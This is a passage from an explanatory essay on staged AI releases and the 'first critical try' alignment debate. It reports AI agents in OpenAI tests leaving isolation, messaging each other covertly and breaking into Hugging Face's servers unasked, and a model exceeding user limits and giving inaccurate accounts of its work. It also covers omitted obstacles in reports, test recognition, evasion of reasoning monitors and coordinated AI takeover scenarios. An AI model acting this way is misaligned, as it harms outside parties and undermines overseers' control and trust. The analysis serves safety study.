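By 2026 OpenAI was also staging the release of its strongest models because of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, says that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the level it calls "Critical". With the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

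OpenAI released Astra two days later to a limited set of organisations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying customers would follow "in the coming days". Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that the first stage was meant to let businesses fix their vulnerabilities. Only a small group of testers received the most advanced hacking functions. In November the company released a specialised model in the same way. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* says that the model went first to a few vetted customers, and that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser.

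This kind of staging gives defenders a head start, but the early stages provide less information about the model. Most of Astra's first users had a version that refused advanced hacking requests. Making those functions widely available will therefore be another first use, and the early users' experience provides little evidence of what will happen then.

The refusals were also imperfect. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would have a 59 per cent chance of at least one success. The risk in practice was presumably lower, because OpenAI had other protections, including software that screens conversations for misuse.

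OpenAI also tested whether its models would attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving a difficult task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. This is a large improvement, though by the 3/*n* rule even 100 tests without an attempt would not rule out a true rate of 3 per cent. OpenAI had based its test on a recent accident, so it was a good test of whether that accident would happen again. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in a different simulation, used by the British government's AI Security Institute, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks.

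OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but shelved it in late September after internal tests. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this could be unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

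This is a good example of a developer finding a fault before release, when it does the least harm. It also shows that a newer model can be less safe in some respects than the one it replaces. But these faults occurred often enough for testers to see them, so the decision is weak evidence about how well OpenAI would detect rare or hidden faults.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after holding back GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's safety document, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, which resembles one of the problems that had stopped GPT-6.1. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

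### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's most serious publicly known failure in 2026 involved a model it never meant to release. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Each agent was a copy of a model that used software tools to work through a task. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

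OpenAI had started training several research models in May and June. It wanted many of the agents to work alone and offline, but they found ways to leave messages for one another and get online. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security staff who dealt with it did not realise how much the agents had been communicating. The staff closed the gaps they knew about, and OpenAI resumed its tests.

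One test measured hacking ability with 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 were 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Agents that could not solve their tasks rarely gave up. They began to look for answers outside the test, and from 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers, though no person had told them to. Some agents refused to take part, and others wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised and then continued.

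Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July. An alarm at OpenAI went off on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the first sighting in May, and the company connected it to the intrusion the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. As with Pathfinder's unexplained restarts, people saw signs of trouble but did not recognise what they meant.

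OpenAI ran the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have, because it wanted to know what its models could do. It already used software to monitor the written reasoning of many of its models during training, but not during this test. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the models' tendency to attack computer systems could fall by a factor of more than 100 with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI produced both results itself, with the benefit of hindsight. If they are right, the test was much more dangerous than the product would have been.

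OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It stopped part of its training for two weeks, isolated its systems more thoroughly and extended its monitoring. For the most severe alerts, it told staff to pause the activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

On 20 September an agent in another training run got past a restriction and used a public chatbot. According to Mint, the monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Detection was much faster than in the summer, but the response was slower than the 30-minute rule would suggest. The company may not have put this alert in its most severe class.

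OpenAI then paused the training of its most capable models until 1 October and resumed it without internet access, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. Before restarting, it had teams of agents attack its defences, and they found previously unknown flaws. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported further weaknesses in its internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said that it had corrected the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. By late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

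### When an AI model's first use begins

The hospital pump's first use is easy to date because its first real job was also its first chance to do harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did harm before they had done any work for customers. They were still being tested, and the model behind most of the attack was not intended for customers, but they could already damage a company that had nothing to do with the test.

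For a system like this, it makes more sense to date first use from the moment the system can affect something outside the test. OpenAI seems to accept much of this. It says in *Path to Astra* that the risk of a model taking unauthorised actions applies during internal development as well as after release, and it delayed parts of Astra's training for that reason. Under this definition, training, internal tests and use by the company's own staff are all stages that come before a launch to a limited group of customers, and each needs its own limits.

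Cutting the model off from the outside world makes the earlier stages safer but less realistic. A model trained without internet access will still have that access when customers use it, and nobody can be sure from the isolated runs how it will behave then. The developer can stage the rollout by what the model can access instead of by how many people use it, starting with a few websites under close supervision.

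A staged rollout also depends on keeping the early group separate from everyone else. A bad file in CrowdStrike's first ring reaches the second only if a person or program promotes it. OpenAI's agents, however, left the place where the company had put them and reached the systems of people who had never agreed to take part. If a model can do that, the size of the early group no longer limits the damage, and the barrier around that group matters far more.

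### Faults that staging may not reveal

Some faults appear only when a program is running on almost every machine. If AT&T had installed its faulty 1990 upgrade on only a few scattered switches, the fault might have caused occasional restarts but no outage. If a developer installs a program on a random 1 per cent of machines, both machines will have it in only 0.01 per cent of pairs. An early group can therefore be large enough to reveal faults in single machines but too small to reveal those that depend on two machines interacting.

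The agents in July are a more recent example. OpenAI concluded that the agents, by sharing discoveries, could do far more together than any could have done alone. Someone who tested one agent at a time would have underestimated what many of them could do.

Other faults take time to appear, and running the software on more machines does not reveal them sooner. Patriot's clock error was harmless for the first few hours, so watching a thousand new batteries for one hour each would have given no warning. OpenAI watched the GPT-4o update for two days after the release, which was long enough to expose flattery, but a user's emotional dependence on a chatbot could take months to develop. On 29 September OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's safety document about "dots", which are always-on agents that run on Astra. Customers who had asked the model questions for a few weeks had not tested how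 it behaves when it runs continuously.

Staging is least useful against a fault whose first failure would be irreversible for everyone. Suppose each copy of an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing such a disaster. If the developer starts with 10,000 copies, there is a 1 per cent chance that this early group reveals the fault, and it can do so only by causing the disaster. Otherwise, the release continues. Once 8 million copies are in use, the chance that at least one causes the disaster is 99.97 per cent. A staged release only delays this outcome unless smaller failures come first and lead people to correct the fault. The break-in at Hugging Face was a smaller failure of this sort, although people disagree about how much anyone can learn about a superintelligence from the failures of weaker systems.

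Staged release could expose bad behaviour that laboratory tests miss if, as Yampolskiy suggests, a system can recognise a test and behave well until it is over. The first customers are real users, so the system would misbehave with them unless it waited for a later stage, when it was powerful enough to succeed.

All its copies would have to wait, so the formula for early groups now helps the developer. If each copy independently had a 1-in-10,000 chance of acting too soon, 10,000 copies would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one that did. But if they all reasoned in the same way, they might all wait, just as fifty battle groups with the same program might all fail together. In July, some copies of the same model joined the attack while others refused. Someone would still have to notice the copy that acted early, and OpenAI reported that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better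 than GPT-6 Astra at evading the software that monitors its reasoning.

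## Whether aligning a superintelligence is a first use of this kind

The LessWrong post *Do we have a plan for the "first critical try" problem?* argues that it is "incredibly rare for software to work on the first test" and takes this as a strong reason to doubt that anyone will align the first dangerous AI on the first try.

Like Lin's slogan, this confuses a program's first test with its first use. The software for *Columbia* and Curiosity had many faults when testing began, and engineers corrected most of them before the software had to work. To use the record as evidence against aligning a superintelligence on the first try, someone has to show that the first dangerous AI will be used without the kind of testing that made those programs reliable. The post's author also asks whether earlier, harmless attempts will provide enough data, and most of the serious disagreement is about this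 question.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* in June 2022 that alignment must work on the first try with a dangerous AI. He considers an AI dangerous once it could kill everyone if it were unaligned, for example by hacking enough computers to build something smarter than itself. He writes that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems, but that a bad enough mistake with a dangerous one would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

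He doesn't think alignment is impossible. With unlimited retries, he would expect people to find out within a hundred years which ideas work. With a textbook from a hundred years in the future, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

The requirement means that failure would be final, but it doesn't establish how likely failure is. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates the difference in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). Someone who sips from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, because if the water contained a deadly poison, they would not live to learn of it. Nobody worries about this, because bottled water almost never contains deadly poison.

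Yudkowsky therefore needs a reason to expect failure. The main one in *AGI Ruin* is that developers have to train a powerful AI in safe conditions and rely on its good behaviour lasting in dangerous ones, because they can't let it try to kill people and then correct it. A more intelligent system also has options that a weaker one lacks, so it may have problems that the weaker one didn't, or problems that developers thought they had fixed may return.

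### Yudkowsky's argument from failed projects

In 2026 Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), largely because he thought people in AI safety kept misunderstanding him. He uses engineering and military failures to make four points.

His first point is that a project can allow only one attempt even if many of its parts allow several. France began building the Maginot Line, a chain of border forts, in 1929. In May 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes forest. French commanders had expected the crossing to take at least three days and probably a week. France could lose a skirmish and fight on, but it could not restart the campaign with better forts. Similarly, the founder of a shoe company can redesign a shoe many times but may have enough money to launch the company only once. Thousands of harmless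 failures by AI models therefore do not show that a failure with superintelligence would be harmless.

This is correct, but it doesn't make failure likely. As a commenter pointed out, Germany also had one attempt, and its plan worked.

Second, a recovery path makes a one-shot project easier, but the project is still one-shot. Yudkowsky compares Viking 1's software updates to an aircraft's wings, which hold it up without making it weightless. Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* is more hopeful about recovery, and argues that even if developers can't solve alignment, they can learn to catch and fix misaligned models. It compares the safeguards to the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. This is a sensible plan for the early AGI systems the essay is about, but a capable AI, unlike a bowling ball, might look for a way past the safeguards.

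Another commenter said recovery depends on whether people can correct a system faster than it goes wrong. France misjudged both speeds, and Viking 1's controllers lost the ability to make corrections. Comparing the two speeds is more useful than arguing about what counts as "one shot", because people can estimate both for a particular AI system.

People also have to be willing to use the recovery path. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, hopes that tools for reading a model's internal workings will catch dangerous failures in time. A participant in the same discussion replied that the company would carry on anyway, for fear that OpenAI would catch up. A leading company will sometimes stop, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, though that delay lasted less than two months.

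Yudkowsky's third point is that tests on AI too weak to kill everyone take place under the wrong conditions. His example is Mars Observer, an $813 million spacecraft that NASA launched in September 1992. NASA lost contact with it 11 months later, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the flight, collected in the pipes and exploded. NASA knew the relevant physics and chemistry very well, but its tests on Earth had not reproduced 11 months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

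Yudkowsky argues that the step from weak AI to superintelligence is far larger than the step from a vacuum chamber to space. The AI can also take the stakes into account. Someone who repays a ten-dollar loan may still steal a billion dollars, because they can see that stealing ten dollars isn't worth the trouble and stealing a billion is. A small loan can expose careless or impulsive thieves but is of little use for detecting a patient one.

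However, Yudkowsky chose Mars Observer because it failed. Curiosity's landing method was also new, and nobody could test it in full, but it worked. His examples show that careful people can fail in a one-shot project, but not how often they do.

Fourth, according to Yudkowsky, good engineers succeed partly because they take on only projects that ought to work for reasons they already understand. An aerospace engineer asked to design a contagious virus that safely stops ageing would refuse, because nobody knows what a finished virus would look like. Engineers must already have a sound idea before NASA's procedures can help them turn it into a working spacecraft.

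He compares AI developers to medieval alchemists or, more politely, to nineteenth-century metallurgists, who had recipes that worked but did not know why. The comparison to metallurgists is less pessimistic than he suggests. They made steel good enough for railways and bridges because they could test each recipe many times under loads like those the steel would have to bear. Their methods were least reliable for loads that nobody had tried, and the first superintelligence would be a similarly untested case.

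Yudkowsky says he never claimed that people can learn nothing from earlier AIs, though critics often attribute that view to him. He also rejects another view they attribute to him, that mathematics could prove an AI safe, because the conditions of use always differ from those of training. A commenter partly disagreed about mathematics and thought a proof could contribute much to making AI safe, as in cryptography, where researchers prove that a protocol is secure under certain assumptions and then work hard to make those assumptions true.

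### One critical try or several

Carlsmith explains what would make a try critical using the term "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a position from which AI could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. Until some AI has this advantage, human safety doesn't depend entirely on the AI's goals. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage.

| Kind of advantage | What a takeover would require | How hard it is to stop AI gaining the advantage |
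|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent tries to take over | Possible, if the rest of the world stays strong enough |
| Coordination | Several agents try, and work together | Harder, because people may need some AIs to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents seek power at about the same time, without working together | Harder still, because cutting off communication between them is not enough |
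| Long-term correlation | Many agents seek power over a long period, without working together | Easier than short-term, because people have time to correct each case |

Suppose a company uses four AI agents to watch a fifth. The fifth can't take over alone, so it has no unilateral advantage. But if all five cooperated, the company might have no defence, so together they would have a coordination advantage. Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI can ever take over. But he thinks that if development continues unchecked, some group of AIs will likely be able to eventually.

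He adds in a footnote that this may not happen at an exact moment. Each new generation might instead have a better chance of succeeding than the last.

Sam Marks, who works on alignment at Anthropic, argued in the 2026 discussion of *Irretrievability* that there will be several critical tries, because each level of AI capability carries some chance of a catastrophe that humanity can't recover from. He wrote that people can reduce the risk at each level by doing research on weaker models, making the world harder to attack, and having weaker AIs do as much useful work as possible. The tries end either in such a catastrophe or when people can safely hand the problem over to AIs.

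Suppose there are five levels, each with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. The chance of getting through all five is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. If preparation halves the risk at each level, the chance rises to 77 per cent.

Kokotajlo also expects several critical tries, but he is much less hopeful. If people had to succeed only once, with the usual amount of overoptimism, he would put their chance at about two in three. Two independent tries at those odds would give a 56 per cent chance of at least one failure. After allowing for secrecy, poor understanding of how AI works and, above all, competition between companies, he puts the chance of failure at 80 or 90 per cent if the companies go ahead with their current plans. These numbers are one person's judgement, but they show that having several tries doesn't necessarily make humanity safer, because each try adds a chance to fail as well as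 experience.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, places most of his hope in handing alignment research over to AIs that will do it well. He also noted that people could then place the first critical try at the handover, at the first moment when the AIs could take over if they all conspired, or at the point when those AIs eventually build a superintelligence. Each choice allows a different amount of testing beforehand.

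### Whether people can learn enough beforehand

In his reply to Yudkowsky, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. He disagrees that they "can't learn anything about alignment from experimentation and failures" before that try, and says Yudkowsky often blurs the two claims.

Christiano thinks ordinary research can teach people a lot. For instance, researchers can create small-scale versions of alignment failures and test whether their tools can explain what a model is doing. He doesn't expect the sudden change in conditions that Yudkowsky fears, because developers will keep training AI as it gradually becomes more intelligent. He also expects AI to speed up alignment research considerably before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He admits this does not solve the problem, since AIs may be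 no better at alignment than people.

He is more worried about whether people will use what they learn. Companies can sell valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it in time. He also expects only a few years between weak AI and very strong AI.

A comment on *Irretrievability* gives an example of knowledge that did not prevent a disaster. According to the commenter, before the Chernobyl disaster at least two people had calculated how a reactor of that type could explode. Changing the design seemed too expensive, so the manuals included instructions to avoid the dangerous conditions. But the control room did not display the figure that operators needed to follow those instructions.

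Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree most clearly about deception. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky supposes that an AI becomes able to fake good behaviour about midway through the sequence of alignment problems. If a superintelligence raises twenty such problems, about ten would appear only after the AI could deceive its testers. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception early, before it is dangerous. He argues that failing to solve it would doom them whether or not the other ten problems existed, while solving it would let them see the later problems and work on them.

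Christiano's reply holds as long as researchers can tell whether they have succeeded. The danger is that they might think they have eliminated deception when they have only taught the AI to hide it better, in which case good test results would be no reassurance. A later problem could also be fatal the first time it appears, even if the AI is honest about everything it knows.

A defender of Yudkowsky objected that he was asking whether people can learn enough, and that critics such as Christiano and Marks had answered only that people can learn something. In the defender's analogy, Alice asks whether they will sell enough paintings to pay the rent, and Bob answers that selling paintings brings in money.

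Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 90 per cent without preparation, and research on weaker models removes two-thirds of it. The research would be very valuable, but a 30 per cent risk would remain. Both sides could say they had predicted this outcome.

The objection is only partly fair to Christiano. He said that people can learn a lot, not merely that they can learn something, and he gave reasons. He understandably took Yudkowsky to be dismissing experiments, because *AGI Ruin* follows its remark about gathering information with many reasons to think that the information will not help much.

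Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, had argued with Yudkowsky about how much later systems will differ from earlier ones. According to the same defender, Shlegeris thinks they may not differ in the ways that matter. Yudkowsky thinks a single important difference would probably be fatal, so Shlegeris must think either that it would take more than one or that each is less likely.

Small changes in these estimates can produce very different conclusions. Suppose there are ten ways in which a superintelligence might differ from the systems people have tested. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being real, there is a 60 per cent chance that none is. If each has a 30 per cent chance, the chance that none is real falls to 3 per cent. But if a disaster requires at least three real differences, there is still a 38 per cent chance of avoiding disaster in the 30 per cent case.

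Greenblatt concluded that the dispute is about how much of what people learn from weaker systems still applies to stronger ones. He thought nothing in Yudkowsky's essay could settle it. Marks agreed, and added that Yudkowsky seldom discusses the best reasons for expecting preparation to help. They are right that stories about forts and spacecraft can't show how much still applies, but neither critic gave an estimate of his own.

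The table shows where the main participants disagree.

| Claim | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Carlsmith | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At some point, a failure will be permanent | Accepts | Accepts | Thinks it likely for groups of AIs but avoidable for a single AI | Accepts, and expects several such points |
| Dangerous AI will be drastically different from AI that people can test safely | Accepts | Rejects, because training will be continuous | Leaves open | Says it depends on how similar the weaker AIs are |
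| Work on weaker AI will not reduce the risk enough | Accepts, on the present course | Expects to learn a lot but fears that people may not act on it | Leaves open | Expects it to reduce the risk substantially |

None of them depends on the premise that a single mistake would be fatal. Yudkowsky himself rejects that premise, so on this point he agrees more with his critics than with Yampolskiy.

### How well the comparison with software holds

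Counts of faults per thousand lines are the best evidence in the software record, but they are almost irrelevant to a trained AI model. They measure mistakes that people made while writing instructions. Programmers write the code that trains a model, but most of the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that the training process sets. Nobody writes these numbers, so a rate of writing mistakes can't be calculated for them. A model may also turn out well even if its training code has a bug.

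But programmers understand ordinary code much better than developers understand AI models. The engineers who found the fault in Ariane 5 could identify the calculation that caused it and explain why it failed. Developers who find bad behaviour in a model usually correct it with more training, which may change other behaviour too. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o had this kind of side effect.

The successful first uses also depended on knowledge that AI developers don't have. Curiosity's engineers could specify how fast the rover should fall at each height, and line 14's engineers could define a safe distance between trains. Carlsmith cites the Moon landing as proof that people sometimes get something complicated right the first time. He writes that they do this by practising in similar enough but less dangerous situations. Apollo 10 rehearsed nearly everything except the last 15 kilometres of the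 descent. Carlsmith thinks the main worry about AI is that no such rehearsal may be possible, and he leaves open whether this is true.

A more optimistic LessWrong post, *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible*, argues that good plans can replace rehearsals. Engineers don't have to build the same bridge a hundred times to know that it is safe, and physicists were satisfied before the first nuclear test that it would not ignite the atmosphere. These are fair examples of success without a full trial, but in both cases a well-tested theory covered the untried event.

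A commenter on *Irretrievability* used the same worry to make the opposite point. Someone who fears that a bomb will ignite the atmosphere gains little by first testing a bomb a tenth as powerful, and then one twice as powerful as that. If ignition needs a certain amount of energy, every test below that amount will look equally safe. The physicists relied on calculation because gradual testing could not have reassured them, and nobody can yet do a similar calculation for a superintelligence.

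The optimistic post also points out that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, never started playing chess as it improved. Its author hopes that limits on weaker AIs will likewise hold for stronger ones. A reader replied that this would not work for a system designed to be general. This is a strong objection, since AlphaGo could only choose legal Go moves, whereas people want an AGI because it can do almost anything.

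An AI may also know when people are testing it, which Kokotajlo considers a huge difference from nearly all other engineering. He imagines spacecraft software whose code nobody can read, with a hidden setting that affects many other parts of the program. The setting is 1 in every test and 0 only when astronauts are aboard, so no number of successful tests would show that the astronauts were safe.

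Ordinary software has come close to this. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and reduced pollution while it lasted. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads, which is encouraging because a more realistic test defeated the deception. But people had written the software to detect a particular laboratory procedure, and it could not detect that the researchers were also testing it. Driving the cars on roads was also reasonably safe, whereas a realistic test of a superintelligence might not be.

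AI developers have one advantage over rocket engineers because an AI model can help design its successor by looking for faults, inventing tests and suggesting corrections. Christiano adds that checking an idea is usually much easier than thinking of it, so people could benefit from an AI's proposals without trusting it completely. The benefit is smaller if the AI is better at making models powerful than at making them safe. Kokotajlo expects this to be true of the first AIs capable of scheming against their developers.

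### What has carried over between models so far

Engineering experience usually carries over in part. A former aerospace engineer who commented on *Irretrievability* described the record of CubeSats, small satellites that universities and companies often build from standard parts. Until about 2009, roughly half either never made contact after launch or fell silent within days. The failure rate later dropped, but only to about 20 per cent. The commenter attributed most of the improvement to companies that launched many copies of the same design and to parts that had already flown on other satellites.

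AI developers rarely reuse parts in this way. According to Kokotajlo, they test many possible improvements separately on a small scale, then combine them in a larger model. A new model can therefore differ from the previous one in many ways at once.

The evidence from OpenAI's releases in 2026 is mixed. GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor in the test that OpenAI had based on an earlier accident, but not in the British government's somewhat different simulation. GPT-6.1 was less safe than Astra in some respects. OpenAI's tests detected this, so they still worked on a more capable model, at least for frequent faults.

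These results suggest that progress on safety carries over only partly from one model to the next. OpenAI did not have to start from the beginning with each model, and the test based on the accident would probably have gone much worse if nothing had carried over. But at least one model was less safe than the one before it. All these models were presumably too weak to disempower humanity, so the results don't directly measure the step that Yudkowsky is worried about.

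Even a perfect record would be limited evidence, because Littlewood and Strigini's rule for a run of successes assumes that the next system resembles the earlier ones, and a superintelligence might not.

A commenter asked whether safety researchers at the leading companies think they learn a great deal from one model to the next, and said the answer would be important evidence. Published predictions would be even better evidence. Before training a new model, a company could predict from its experience with weaker ones how often the new model will deceive testers or exceed its authority, and outsiders could compare the predictions with the results. Christiano thinks that people with his views would have beaten Yudkowsky if both had made concrete predictions about AI over the previous decade. A public record of companies' predictions would show how quickly their accuracy falls as the gap between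 models grows.
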